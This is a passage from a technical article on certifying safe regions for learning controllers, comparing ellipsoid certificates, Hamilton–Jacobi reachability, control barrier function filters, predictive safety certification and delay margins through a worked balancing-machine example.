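All the constraints are needed. Mao and colleagues also compute the largest ellipsoid that fits in the safety set, without requiring invariance, and use it to measure how close the plant is to danger. For the balancing machine, that ellipsoid would be the whole interval from −6 to 6, including leans from which recovery isn't guaranteed.

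With the backup u = −0.6x, each step halves the balancing machine's lean, since 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, and adds an error of at most 0.1. The motor reaches its limit at a lean of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 degrees. If the ellipsoid ends there, then P = 1/0.83² = 1.44 and κ = 1.44 × 0.1² = 0.0144. With φ = 0.24, α can be 0.31, and the bound on V after one step is 0.31 + 0.074, or about 0.38. This is well below 1, so the proof works, but it only covers leans up to 0.83 degrees, while the true region extends to 4.

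### Playing against the worst error

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart, so the unsafe states are those in which they are closer. The method finds all the states from which the second aircraft could force a conflict whatever the first one does. From any other state, the first aircraft can keep its distance, and the calculation also produces the manoeuvres it needs.

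Control of a plant with model error can be treated as a game in which the controller chooses actions to keep the plant away from unsafe states and an imaginary opponent chooses errors to drive it there. Bansal and colleagues explain that real errors needn't react to anything. A guarantee still has to cover whichever possible error happens to be worst for the chosen action. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), a current statement of the method, lets the error depend on actions up to the present moment but not on later ones.

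Let s(x) be the distance from the state to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. For the balancing machine, s(x) = 6 − |x|. The value function G_k(x) is the smallest distance that the plant will have over the next k steps if the controller chooses the best actions and the errors are the worst possible. It starts as G_0(x) = s(x), and each further step follows from the one before, with f(x, u, w) as the next state:

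G_{k+1}(x) = min{ s(x), max over u of min over w of G_k(f(x, u, w)) }.

The order of the maximum and minimum matters because the controller must commit to an action before the error occurs. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that, in the general method, the sign of the value indicates whether the controller can achieve the task from a given state. Here, a value of zero or more means that the controller can keep the plant safe for k steps.

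At a lean of 5 degrees, the balancing machine is 1 degree from falling, so G_0 = 1. After one step with the best push and the worst error, it leans 5.1 degrees, so G_1 = 0.9. The value keeps dropping and becomes negative at the eighth step. From a lean of 3 degrees, the worst next lean is 2.9 degrees, so the machine will never be closer to falling than its current 3 degrees, and the value stays at 3 for any number of steps.

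For plants that move continuously, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

min{ ∂G/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇G·f(x, u, w), s(x) − G } = 0.

Here f is the plant's rate of change, and ∇G·f is the rate at which the value changes as the plant moves. Solvers start from G = s at the end of the time horizon and work backwards. The backup controller takes the maximising action at each state. *DeepReach* (2020) points out that most mechanical systems depend linearly on the action and the disturbance, so this inner optimisation has an explicit solution. For the balancing machine, the solution is to push with full force against the lean.

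The ellipsoid method certifies one linear backup, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi method finds the best backup of any kind, so on this example it recovers all 4 degrees. However, its region starts too large and shrinks toward that answer. The leans with non-negative value extend to 6 degrees at first, 5.82 after one step, 5.65 after two, 4.77 after ten and 4.02 after 50. If an engineer stops the computation early, the region is too large and the guarantee lasts only as long as the horizon.

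Chen and Sankaranarayanan's monitor uses a fixed horizon of this kind, checking whether some sequence of actions would keep the plant safe N steps ahead, whatever the disturbances. A lean of 4.5 degrees would pass this test for every N up to 14. Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the test shows that a safe control input exists but not that the controller in use will choose it. A recoverable region requires a proof that one particular backup controller will keep the plant safe indefinitely.

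### The price of a grid

To solve the equation, the standard software stores G at the points of a grid. The balancing machine needs one row of points, but every further state variable multiplies their number. With 100 points per variable, the comparison with an ellipsoid is as follows:

| State variables | Separate entries in P | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 million |
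| 6 | 21 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 78 | 10²⁴ |

A grid over six state variables, with 100 points per variable, takes 8 terabytes to store at eight bytes per point. A quadrotor model usually has twelve variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity.

Testing grid points by simulation has the same problem. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculated that testing 11 variables with 100 divisions each, at one microsecond per simulation, would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow about 17 divisions per variable, or one every 20 degrees for an angle. Even then, the test would not establish whether the states between the grid points are safe.

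Bansal and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the computation that the grid method needs. Some plants split into smaller subsystems that engineers can analyse separately. For linear plants, another formula gives the value at a single chosen state without a grid. Neither helps with a nonlinear plant whose variables all affect one another. The grid method handles nonlinear plants and regions of any shape, so it is the better choice for a plant with a few variables. The ellipsoid is often the only practical choice for a large plant.

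### Where the other three degrees went

The certificate for u = −0.6x covers about a fifth of the balancing machine's region because it requires the backup to stay linear. Past 0.83 degrees, the formula −0.6x gives a force larger than the motor can produce, so the proof no longer applies, even though the machine can still recover with the motor at full force. The ellipsoid doesn't contribute to the loss, since in one dimension it is an interval, which is the right shape for the region.

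A gentler gain reaches the motor's limit later, so its certificate covers more:

| Backup | Certified up to | Lean the worst errors can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6x | 0.83° | 0.2° |
| −0.3x | 1.67° | 0.5° |
| −0.2x | 2.5° | 1° |
| −0.15x | 3.33° | 2° |
| −0.125x | 4° | 4° |
| −0.6x, limited to ±0.5 | 4° | 0.2°, from any lean below 4° |

A solver that is free to choose both the gain and the ellipsoid, with suitable α and φ, approaches the −0.125 row and certifies the whole region. However, maximising volume alone is a poor way to design a backup, because the resulting controller is weak. Even without errors it needs about 27 steps to halve a lean, and with the worst errors it may never bring the machine any closer to upright. Requiring faster recovery by setting α to 0.9 reduces the largest certified lean to about 3.2 degrees.

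The last row shows the controller an engineer would want. It pushes with −0.6x near upright and with full force everywhere else. Its proof is easy here because the worst next lean from anywhere between 0.83 and 4 degrees is 1.1x − 0.4, which is never more than x. The LMI above can't express this proof because it requires u = Fx throughout.

Several linear backups can also be combined. Wang and colleagues enlarge the safe region in *RSimplex* by using more than one candidate backup. On the balancing machine, the gains −0.15, −0.3 and −0.6 are almost enough. The first covers leans up to 3.33 degrees but might leave the machine at 2 degrees, outside the range of the second. With −0.2 added between these two, each backup brings the machine into the range of the next, and the four together return it from 3.33 degrees to within a fraction of a degree of upright.

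The ellipsoid's shape matters more as the number of state variables grows. If the true region were a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79 per cent of it with two variables, 31 per cent with four and 0.25 per cent with ten. Real regions aren't boxes, so these figures illustrate only the trend and can't be used to predict the result for a particular plant. Bak and colleagues list both causes, the ban on saturation (the motor being at its limit) and the restriction to ellipsoids.

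They also measured the combined loss on a pendulum with four state variables and a limited motor. Checking at run time whether the plant could return to the ellipsoid enlarged the usable region by 227 per cent. In simulation, the largest possible enlargement appeared to be 247 per cent. The ellipsoid alone therefore held about 29 per cent of the states that were recoverable in simulation, and the run-time check raised this to about 94 per cent. The journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), describes the improvement more loosely, as a region "over twice as large".

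Using a linear model also restricts the region. A pendulum's equations are nonlinear, and a linear model fits them well only near upright. In their example, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the angle within 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, so that the approximation error stays small. The certificate then excludes larger angles, even if the real pendulum could recover from them. Allowing a wider range of angles puts a larger approximation error into w, which also shrinks the region.

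Nonlinear reachability tools avoid the linear model but add their own approximations. They usually enclose the plant's reachable states in a slightly larger set, then enclose that set's successors in another, and so on. Yang and colleagues explain that the excess tends to grow over time, sometimes so much that the calculation never converges. When it converges, it can miss many recoverable states, which makes the monitor switch to the backup unnecessarily. The result can also be too large for the monitor to store. In an example from Bak and colleagues, a tool needed about 300 kilobytes per time step for a biological model with nine variables.

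All these approximations err on the safe side, which leaves the learning policy less room to explore. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) accept that such verified sets are generally conservative. They require the backup to return the plant to one of these sets, but let the plant travel outside it in between. Learned certificates are more problematic because their approximation errors can place unsafe states inside the certified region.

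### What a learned region still needs

A neural network can store a value function without a grid. *DeepReach* trains one to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at sampled states, which makes the computation feasible for plants with many state variables. But a network with a small average error can still be inaccurate at the edge of the region, where safety depends on accuracy.

Suppose a network puts the balancing machine's limit at 4.1 degrees instead of 4, which is 2.5 per cent too high. From 4.1 degrees the machine falls only if the errors push outward nearly all the time, so it would almost certainly recover in all of a million simulated runs with errors drawn evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The certificate would still be false, and a fault that pushes steadily in one direction, such as a misaligned sensor or an off-centre load, would expose it.

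Much of the work on learning these functions leaves out the worst-case error. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most of the methods it covers either have no disturbance or sample it at random. The safe regions these methods produce may be useful for training, but they are not robust invariant sets. For the balancing machine, a method with no disturbance would converge on 5 degrees instead of 4.

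The backup that comes with a learned value function can fail even when the function is nearly right, because it takes its action from the slope of the network's output, and that slope can still be wrong. If the slope has the wrong sign at a lean of 3.9 degrees, the backup pushes the wrong way, and one step carries the machine to between 4.69 and 4.89 degrees, past the 4-degree limit of the recoverable region.

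Certifying a learned region requires proving two statements about the deployed network. Every state it labels recoverable must lie in the safety set, and from each of those states, the action the backup actually takes must lead to another state in the region for every error within the bound. Tests alone can't establish either statement, for the same reason that measurements alone can't establish an error bound. A Lipschitz constant for the network and the plant can cover the states between tests, but the tests must then form a dense grid, so their number again grows exponentially with the state dimension.

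An ellipsoid is much easier to check. The proof requires only that a few matrices be positive definite, which a computer can confirm from their eigenvalues, with allowance for rounding. This takes a fraction of a second even with dozens of variables, and the check is valid however the matrices were found.

It makes sense, then, to let any method propose a region and have a separate tool certify it. *Safe operation region estimation and certification* takes this approach to make certification scale, on the grounds that classical reachability methods cannot formally certify learned approximations. Yang and colleagues do something similar without a neural network. Their software searches for a barrier certificate, a function B that is positive on unsafe states, is at most zero on starting states, and never increases while the backup is in control, whatever the disturbance. The plant therefore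 can't reach an unsafe state from one with B ≤ 0. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B needn't shrink towards a resting state, which suits one of their examples, a water tank whose level keeps cycling between limits.

The search software sometimes returns wrong answers because of numerical errors. Yang and colleagues therefore check each candidate with Z3, a program for deciding logical formulas, which looks for a state where one of the conditions fails. If it finds one, they adjust the search settings and rerun the search. They applied the method to the tank, which has one continuous variable, and to a car approaching a stop sign, which has two. They also cite an industrial system with ten, but only for the search step.

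## Which actions are safe in each state

The recoverable region is a set of states, but a learning policy chooses actions, so the monitor needs a set of allowed actions for each state. For example, a gentle push that is harmless when the balancing machine is upright can put it beyond recovery when it is already leaning 3.8 degrees.

As before, R is the recoverable region and f(x, u, w) is the next state. The allowed actions in state x are

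U(x) = {u within the motor's limits : f(x, u, w) lies in R for every w within the error bound}.

The exploration region consists of the pairs (x, u) with x in R and u in U(x), less the margin for delay. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, use the same test for linear plants. Every state in R has at least one allowed action, namely the backup's action.

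### Less choice near the edge

When the balancing machine leans to the positive side, its worst next lean is 1.1x + u + 0.1. This must not exceed 4 degrees, so

u ≤ 3.9 − 1.1x.

| Lean | Allowed pushes | Share of the motor's range |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | −0.5 to 0.5 | 100% |
| 3.2° | −0.5 to 0.38 | 88% |
| 3.5° | −0.5 to 0.05 | 55% |
| 3.8° | −0.5 to −0.28 | 22% |
| 4° | −0.5 only | 0% |

At 3 degrees the learner may try any action, even a full push in the direction of the lean. At 4 degrees it may only take the backup's action. Between these angles, the range of allowed actions shrinks steadily. The learner can never test a push of zero at 3.8 degrees, for example, and has to infer the result from leans of 3.5 degrees or less, where a push of zero is still safe.

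A smaller error bound allows more actions because it moves the edge of R outward and brings the worst-case next lean closer to the predicted one. Halving the bound to 0.05 moves the edge to 4.5 degrees and raises the largest allowed push at a lean of 3.8 degrees from −0.28 to 0.27.

For most plants, U(x) has no such simple formula. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) replaces the formula with a learned function of the state and action, and tightens the safety condition to cover both the function's approximation error and the mismatch between model and plant. A continuous approximation always has a largest error on a bounded region, but the tightening only works if the engineers know how large that error is.

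### Switching on the state alone

The simplest monitor checks only the state, not the proposed action. It runs the learning policy while the state is inside some set and switches to the backup when the state leaves it.

In continuous time, that set can in theory be R itself. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues base this on Nagumo's 1942 theorem in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. If the backup never moves the state outward from any point on the boundary, switching to it at the boundary is soon enough. They add that no such theorem exists in general for discrete-time plants. On the balancing machine, for example, a switch set at 4 degrees leaves the learner in charge at 3.8 degrees, where a full outward push and the worst error take the machine to 4.78 degrees before the switch acts. The backup can no longer guarantee recovery from there.

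A switch based only on the state therefore has to act earlier, while every push the motor can produce, combined with the worst error, still leads to a state in R. This requires an extra strip of margin inside the edge, as wide as the farthest the plant can move outward in one step. A monitor that checks the action first doesn't need this strip, because it can reject an unsafe push before the motor applies it.

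A state switch also overrides good actions. At 3.2 degrees of tilt, 88 per cent of the motor's range is safe, but the switch must replace whatever the learner proposes, even a push that would bring the machine upright.

In return, the monitor needs very little computation at run time. Engineers work out the backup, the region and the inner set offline, so the monitor only checks one condition, such as whether xᵀPx is below a threshold, and solves no optimisation problem that could fail. The main practical problem is chattering, in which control flips rapidly between learner and backup at the boundary. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues suggest holding the backup for a short time after each switch. The hold has to be long enough to stop the chattering without keeping the learner from acting most of the time.

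### Filtering with a control barrier function

A safety filter can keep most of the learner's action and change only the unsafe part. The usual design relies on a control barrier function h and the condition that Trakas and colleagues use:

h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x).

The margin c has to cover the most that model error can lower h in one step. For the balancing machine, h(x) = 4 − |x| and c = 0.1. If the learner proposes u_L, the filter solves

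minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over u within the motor's limits, subject to the condition above.

When the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. In continuous time, the condition is linear for any plant whose rate of change has the form f(x) + g(x)u, which covers most mechanical systems. For the balancing machine, the program reduces to clipping the proposal. If the learner proposes 0.2 at a lean of 3.8 degrees, the filter with γ = 1 applies −0.28, whereas a switch would apply −0.5.

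The parameter γ sets how early the filter acts. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in R, which gives exactly the set U(x). With γ = 0.2, the plant may use up at most a fifth of its remaining distance to the edge in one step. The largest allowed push in the direction of the lean is then:

| Lean | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3° | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
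| 3.8° | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.44 |
| 4° | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A small γ makes control smoother but restricts the learner's actions even when the system is far from danger. At 3 degrees, for example, every push is safe, but the filter with γ = 0.2 requires a push against the lean. A γ close to 1 is the natural choice for exploration unless noise or a slow actuator requires gentler corrections.

The function h has to come from somewhere. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, construct it from any convex invariant set with the resting state in its interior. They measure how far the set would have to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through x, and subtract that factor from 1. For an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 this gives

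h(x) = 1 − √(xᵀPx).

The ellipsoid certificate from the previous section therefore provides a barrier function without further work. If wᵀPw is at most κ for every allowed error w, the margin is c = √κ. With γ = 1, the backup's action satisfies the resulting condition everywhere inside the ellipsoid. This follows from the inequality used to certify the ellipsoid.

Filtering can take little computation at run time. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues tested their filter on an electric motor whose controller acts every 150 microseconds. They solved the quadratic program offline for all states and proposals, and stored the solution as a table of 127 regions, each with a linear formula. Finding the right region and evaluating its formula took at most 28 microseconds. Lower values of their counterpart of γ made the corrections on the real motor earlier and smoother.

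### When no action passes

The quadratic program may have no solution at some states. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for this when there is a single linear condition a₁u₁ + … + a_nu_n ≥ b and a separate limit on each actuator. The test sets every actuator to whichever limit makes its term largest. If the sum is still below b, no action satisfies the condition.

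An action can pass the test now and still lead to a state where no available action passes. Suppose an engineer builds the filter for the balancing machine from the safety set, with h(x) = 6 − |x|, and sets γ = 1. At a lean of 4.5 degrees the program has a solution, so the filter detects no problem. But the machine is already outside the recoverable region, and the worst errors can topple it even if the motor pushes at full strength. At 5.9 degrees, one step before the machine falls, the condition requires a push of −0.59, which the motor can't produce. A barrier function built from R avoids this problem because the backup's action is always a solution.

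If γ is too small, the condition can also have no solution, even where there is no danger. For example, suppose the engineer uses the correct function, h(x) = 4 − |x|, with γ = 0.02. At upright, h is 4, so the condition requires the predicted h to be at least 0.98 × 4 + 0.1 = 4.02, which is above its maximum of 4. Raising γ to 0.025 solves the problem. At the edge of the region, h is zero, so γ has no effect. With c set to 0.2, the condition at 4 degrees requires a push of −0.6 for any value of γ.

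Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, generalize this distinction to linear plants with linear safety limits. They identify offline which conflicts tuning can remove and which require a new design. In one example, an object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 2 in either direction, under five safety limits. At position 2 and velocity −2.8 it satisfies all five, but the filter requires an acceleration of at least 2.6. They changed two parameters, which excluded some starting states, and then calculated that the filter would always have a solution if its remaining parameter was at least 7/19, or about 0.37. Their certificate assumes an exact model, so a plant with model error would need an additional margin.

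Many implementations ensure that the filter always returns an action by adding slack, a penalised amount by which the filter may violate the condition. The action may then be unsafe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this method and states that the guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. In the example with c = 0.2, a slack of 0.1 lets the filter apply −0.5 at 4 degrees, and an error of 0.2 then takes the machine to 4.1.

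Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, add a corrective term to the learner's action instead of solving an optimisation problem. The term grows without limit as the plant nears the edge of the safe set. A lower gain on this term delays the correction until the plant is closer to the edge, but they warn that the required input may then exceed what the actuators can deliver. The formula always returns an action, but in their safety proof they assume that the plant can carry it out.

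A solver can also fail when a solution exists. Autenrieb and colleagues ran a standard interior-point solver on 1,920 solvable problems, and it failed to report success on seven. All seven were close to the limit of what the actuators could do, which is where a safety filter matters most. Their own algorithm solved all 1,920 and correctly classified the benchmark's 640 other problems as unsolvable. It finishes in a number of steps fixed by the number of actuators. Rounding can still hide the sign of a very small difference, so they also describe a check that classifies each result as feasible, infeasible or unresolved. As a fallback, they suggest the action from the exact test, which sets every actuator to its most helpful limit.

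Inside a certified region, an even simpler fallback is to apply the backup's action whenever the solver returns nothing usable. The learner loses control for that step but the guarantee still holds, whereas no fallback can restore the guarantee outside the region.

### A plan in reserve

Predictive safety certification doesn't require the whole recoverable region in advance. Engineers need only a small set in which a known controller can keep the plant safe for ever. At run time, the filter searches for a plan that leads back to this set. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's scheme, each step goes as follows:

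1. The filter receives the state and the learner's proposed action.
2. An optimiser looks for a plan of N steps that ends in the known safe set and breaks no limit on the way, whatever the errors do. Among all such plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. The filter applies the first action and stores the rest of the plan.
4. If the optimiser finds no plan at the next step, the filter applies the next action from the stored one. When the stored plan runs out, the plant is in the known safe set and that set's controller takes over.

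The plant rarely follows a plan to its end. As long as new plans are found, the learner keeps controlling the plant and the stored plan goes unused.

For the balancing machine, the known safe set can be the small region that the backup u = −0.6x certifies, which reaches 0.83 degrees. A longer plan can start from further out:

| Steps in the plan, N | Largest lean with a valid plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12° |
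| 5 | 2.03° |
| 10 | 2.78° |
| 20 | 3.53° |
| 40 | 3.93° |

With a long enough horizon, the filter recovers nearly all of the 4 degrees, even though the certificate covers only a fifth of them. A shorter horizon still restricts the learner well inside the edge. At a lean of 3 degrees with N = 20, a valid 19-step plan must exist from the worst possible next lean, so that lean can't exceed 3.48 degrees. This limits pushes in the direction of the lean to 0.08, although a push of 0.5 would be safe.

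A plan that fixes every push in advance would not work, because the machine's instability magnifies the errors. After seven steps, the actual lean could differ from the planned one by 0.95 degrees either way, which is more than the safe set can absorb. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore plan a path for an error-free copy of the plant and add a correction that pulls the real plant towards it. If z is the planned lean and v the planned push, the motor applies

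u = v − 0.6(x − z).

At each step, the difference between x and z then halves before increasing by at most 0.1 degrees, so it never exceeds 0.2 degrees. The real machine therefore stays in a tube that extends 0.2 degrees either side of the plan. The correction uses at most 0.12 of the motor's force, which leaves 0.38 for the plan. Engineers calculate the tube and the tightened limits offline, so at run time the optimiser only plans for the error-free copy.

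If the solver finds no solution, the controller can safely follow the stored plan, provided that the error bound holds. The plan allows for every error within the bound, so it remains valid after the plant has moved. The controller can also follow the plan if the solver crashes or runs out of time, as long as it can still read the stored actions.

In a simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger used the scheme to gather data about a mass on a spring, starting from a model whose parameters were 20 per cent off. The learner's input mixed slow and fast oscillations to reveal the plant's behaviour. Unfiltered, this input drove the plant past its limits within the first few steps. The filter kept the plant within them and changed the input only near the edge of the region. They estimated the tube from 600 measurements and gave it a 97 per cent probability of being valid, so the guarantee was probabilistic.

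Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, plan with the confidence intervals of a Gaussian process instead of a fixed bound. In a simulated pendulum task, their algorithm repeatedly chose the state and action where the model's predictions were most uncertain, provided that a safe return plan existed. With one-step plans, it could explore only just outside the known safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans gave the best exploration. With five steps, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan became so large that few plans still fitted into the safe set. A longer horizon therefore helps only while the model is accurate enough to support it. The paper's safety theorem does not cover these runs, because they scaled the confidence intervals by the customary β = 2.

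They also tried planning two paths at once, one for returning safely and a longer one for gathering data. The two paths had to share only their first action. This improved exploration at every horizon above one step. The return path can be short and uninformative because the plant will probably never follow it.

### The filters on one pendulum

Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum with a perfectly known model. To try to force a violation, they alternated the proposed input between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other for six seconds. Every filter kept the pendulum within its limits.

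The switch with an ellipsoidal region used only a small part of the safe states and chattered badly at the boundary. Using a region from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which took about a minute to compute on a laptop, reduced both problems. The control barrier function filter removed the chattering, but its hand-built function covered a smaller region than the reachability method. The predictive filter with a 20-step horizon changed the proposed inputs least overall, while the one with a 2-step horizon changed them most. The longer horizon needed several orders of magnitude more computation at run time than the other methods.

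For a plant with a few state variables and a good certificate, a control barrier function filter built from the certified region seems the best choice because it is fast and the certificate guarantees that it has a solution. Predictive certification is more attractive when engineers can certify only a small region and have computing time to spare.

All the filters did much worse than an ideal one that knew the proposed inputs in advance. The ideal filter overrode the input for about the first two seconds, which brought the pendulum to a state from which all the later proposed inputs were safe. A filter for an exploring policy can't do this, because the policy's next actions depend partly on random noise.

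## The margin for response time, computation and sensing delay

Measuring the state, choosing an action and applying it all take time, which the monitors and filters described so far do not account for. During that time, the learning policy's last action keeps driving the plant. Engineers therefore leave a delay margin, a strip along the inside edge of the recoverable region, so that the plant is still in the region when the backup takes effect.

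The margin has to allow for the worst action the learner could take during the delay before braking. Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the lorry, and needs 25 metres to stop. If full braking starts half a second late, the car covers another 10 metres first and still stops within 35 metres. But the learning policy may be accelerating the car during that half-second. At 3 metres per second squared, the car reaches 21.5 metres per second and needs 39.3 metres in all. With a full second of delay at the same acceleration, it would need about 55 metres and hit the lorry.

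### Where the time goes

Delay builds up along the whole path from the plant to the computer and back. The table gives a possible delay budget for the balancing machine, based on assumed times.

| Component | Cause | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The lean crosses the limit just after a measurement, and the next one is a full step away | up to 100 ms |
| Sensing | The sensor takes its reading and smooths out noise | 15 ms |
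| Communication | Signals travel to the computer and on to the motor | 5 ms |
| Computation | The monitor checks the lean and the backup works out its push | 40 ms |
| Actuator lag | The motor's force builds up | 60 ms |

The total is 220 milliseconds, or three steps after rounding up.

The sampling interval often accounts for the largest part of the margin. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014), in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, mention clinical trials of blood-sugar control in which the controller could give insulin only every 30 minutes. But a predictive controller that samples twice as often must plan twice as many steps to cover the same period, so it has a larger optimisation problem to solve in less time.

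### From the worst action to a limit

The derivation works backwards from the recoverable region R, one step of delay at a time. Let E₀ = R, and let

E_{k+1} = {x in R : f(x, u, w) lies in E_k for every possible action u and every w within the error bound}.

A state is in E_k if the plant stays in R through k steps of the worst actions and errors. Since the definition covers every action the actuators can produce, the margin requires no assumption about the learner.

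For the balancing machine, the worst step combines a full outward push of 0.5 degrees with an error of 0.1. If c_k is the limit for k steps, then 1.1c_{k+1} + 0.6 = c_k. Starting from c₀ = 4, this gives

c_k = 10/1.1^k − 6.

| Steps before the backup acts, k | Exploration limit | Limit from maximum speed × delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4° | 4° |
| 1 | 3.09° | 3° |
| 2 | 2.26° | 2° |
| 3 | 1.51° | 1° |
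| 4 | 0.83° | 0° |
| 5 | 0.21° | none |
| 6 | none | none |

The row for k = 1 describes the state-based switch from the previous section when the only delay is the wait for the next sample. With the budget above, k is 3 and the learner may explore only up to 1.51 degrees. Cutting 20 milliseconds from the computation or the actuator lag would reduce k to 2 and raise the limit to 2.26 degrees. At k = 6 the learner has no safe region to explore, because even an upright machine could reach 4.6 degrees before the backup acts.

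The last column uses a common shortcut. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. Inside R, the balancing machine moves outward fastest at the edge, by 1 degree per step, so the shortcut removes 1 degree for each step of delay. This is safe but removes more of the region than necessary, because the machine moves more slowly at smaller leans. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to a barrier function, adding a margin of about L × M × Δt, where M is the plant's maximum speed, Δt is the sampling interval, and L is an upper bound on how fast the barrier function changes with the state.

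Kaynama and colleagues use the shortcut for a related problem: a plant can leave the safety set and return between two samples. If every sample lies at least M × Δt inside the edge, the path between samples can't reach the edge. They build this margin into the calculation of the region. Starting from a state known to be safe, they pick a random direction and search along it for the farthest state from which some sequence of held actions keeps all the samples inside the set shrunk by that margin. They repeat this for many directions and take the smallest convex set containing the results. For a linear plant with convex limits, every state in that set is safe. The method worked on a flight-control problem with twelve variables, far too many for a grid. But it covers a finite horizon and a plant without disturbances, so it doesn't produce a robust invariant set.

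A margin that is too wide can make a task impossible. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derived less cautious safety conditions than earlier ones for actions that stay constant between samples. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, the new conditions allowed both to complete their missions in cases where the earlier conditions failed.

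Many published switching rules err in the opposite direction by looking too short a time ahead. The rule in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches to the backup when the state predicted for the end of the current control period lies outside the safe region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that several formula-based rules also look only one period ahead. One period is enough if the backup's action takes effect within it. On the balancing machine with the 220-millisecond budget, a monitor that allowed for only one step would leave the learner in control at 3 degrees. Three steps of the worst pushes and errors would then take the machine to almost 6 degrees, where the backup is not guaranteed to recover it.

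### A motor that reverses slowly

The table assumes that the motor at first doesn't respond to the backup, then applies its full command at once. Most actuators change their output gradually. Suppose the motor's push can change by at most 0.25 degrees per step, and the learner is pushing outward with full force when the backup takes over. The next four pushes are 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5 degrees. Working backwards from 4 degrees, with the worst error at each step, gives a maximum safe lean of 2.72 degrees at takeover.

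If the engineers instead counted the first three of those steps as pure delay, with the learner still pushing at full force, the limit would be 1.51 degrees. Modeling the motor therefore allows 1.2 degrees more exploration without new hardware.

A safety filter can include the same limit. The filter of Autenrieb and colleagues chooses the change in each actuator's setting instead of the setting itself, and that change must respect both the actuator's range and its maximum rate. The problem keeps the same form, so their exact test for whether a safe action exists still works. The test also detects cases in which an actuator is strong enough but can't reach the required setting in time.

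### When the reading is wrong

Sensing error lowers the limits further. If the measured lean may be wrong by 0.2 degrees either way, a reading of 1.4 degrees can mean a true lean of 1.6. Every limit in the table must therefore come down by 0.2 degrees before the monitor compares it with a reading. The limit for k = 3 would fall from 1.51 to 1.31 degrees, and the limit for k = 5 would fall to only 0.01 degrees.

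For an ellipsoidal region xᵀPx ≤ 1, if every possible sensing error e satisfies √(eᵀPe) ≤ ε, the monitor requires √(x̂ᵀPx̂) ≤ 1 − ε for the measured state x̂. In the earlier example, V = p²/16 + q²/4, where p is the lean and q its rate. Errors of up to 0.2 degrees in p and 0.1 degrees per second in q give an ε of about 0.07, which lowers the threshold for V from 1 to about 0.86.

The backup reads the same faulty sensor, which can do more damage than the shift in the limit. The gentlest backup from the ellipsoid comparison, u = −0.125x, could hold the machine anywhere up to 4 degrees. If its readings are always 0.2 degrees too low, it pushes slightly too weakly. With the worst model errors, the machine then drifts from upright past 4 degrees in 64 steps, so no recoverable region is left. The stronger backup, −0.6x limited to ±0.5, keeps the whole 4 degrees because it still pushes with full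 force at the edge, where the sensor reads 3.8 degrees. Engineers therefore need to include sensing error in the backup's certificate as well as in the margin.

*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) adds a term to the barrier function's safety condition. The term is the largest possible distance between the true state and the last estimate, multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the action. Larger corrections therefore need a larger margin, since their effect may depend on the part of the state that the sensor measured incorrectly.

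### A filter that needs T seconds

A safety filter's own computation also takes time. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, calculate the necessary margin for linear plants with bounded disturbances. Their filter uses a control barrier function h in continuous time. For a state x and an action u, they define the residual

r(x, u) = −∇h(x)·(Ax + Bu) − α(h(x)) + d‖∇h(x)‖.

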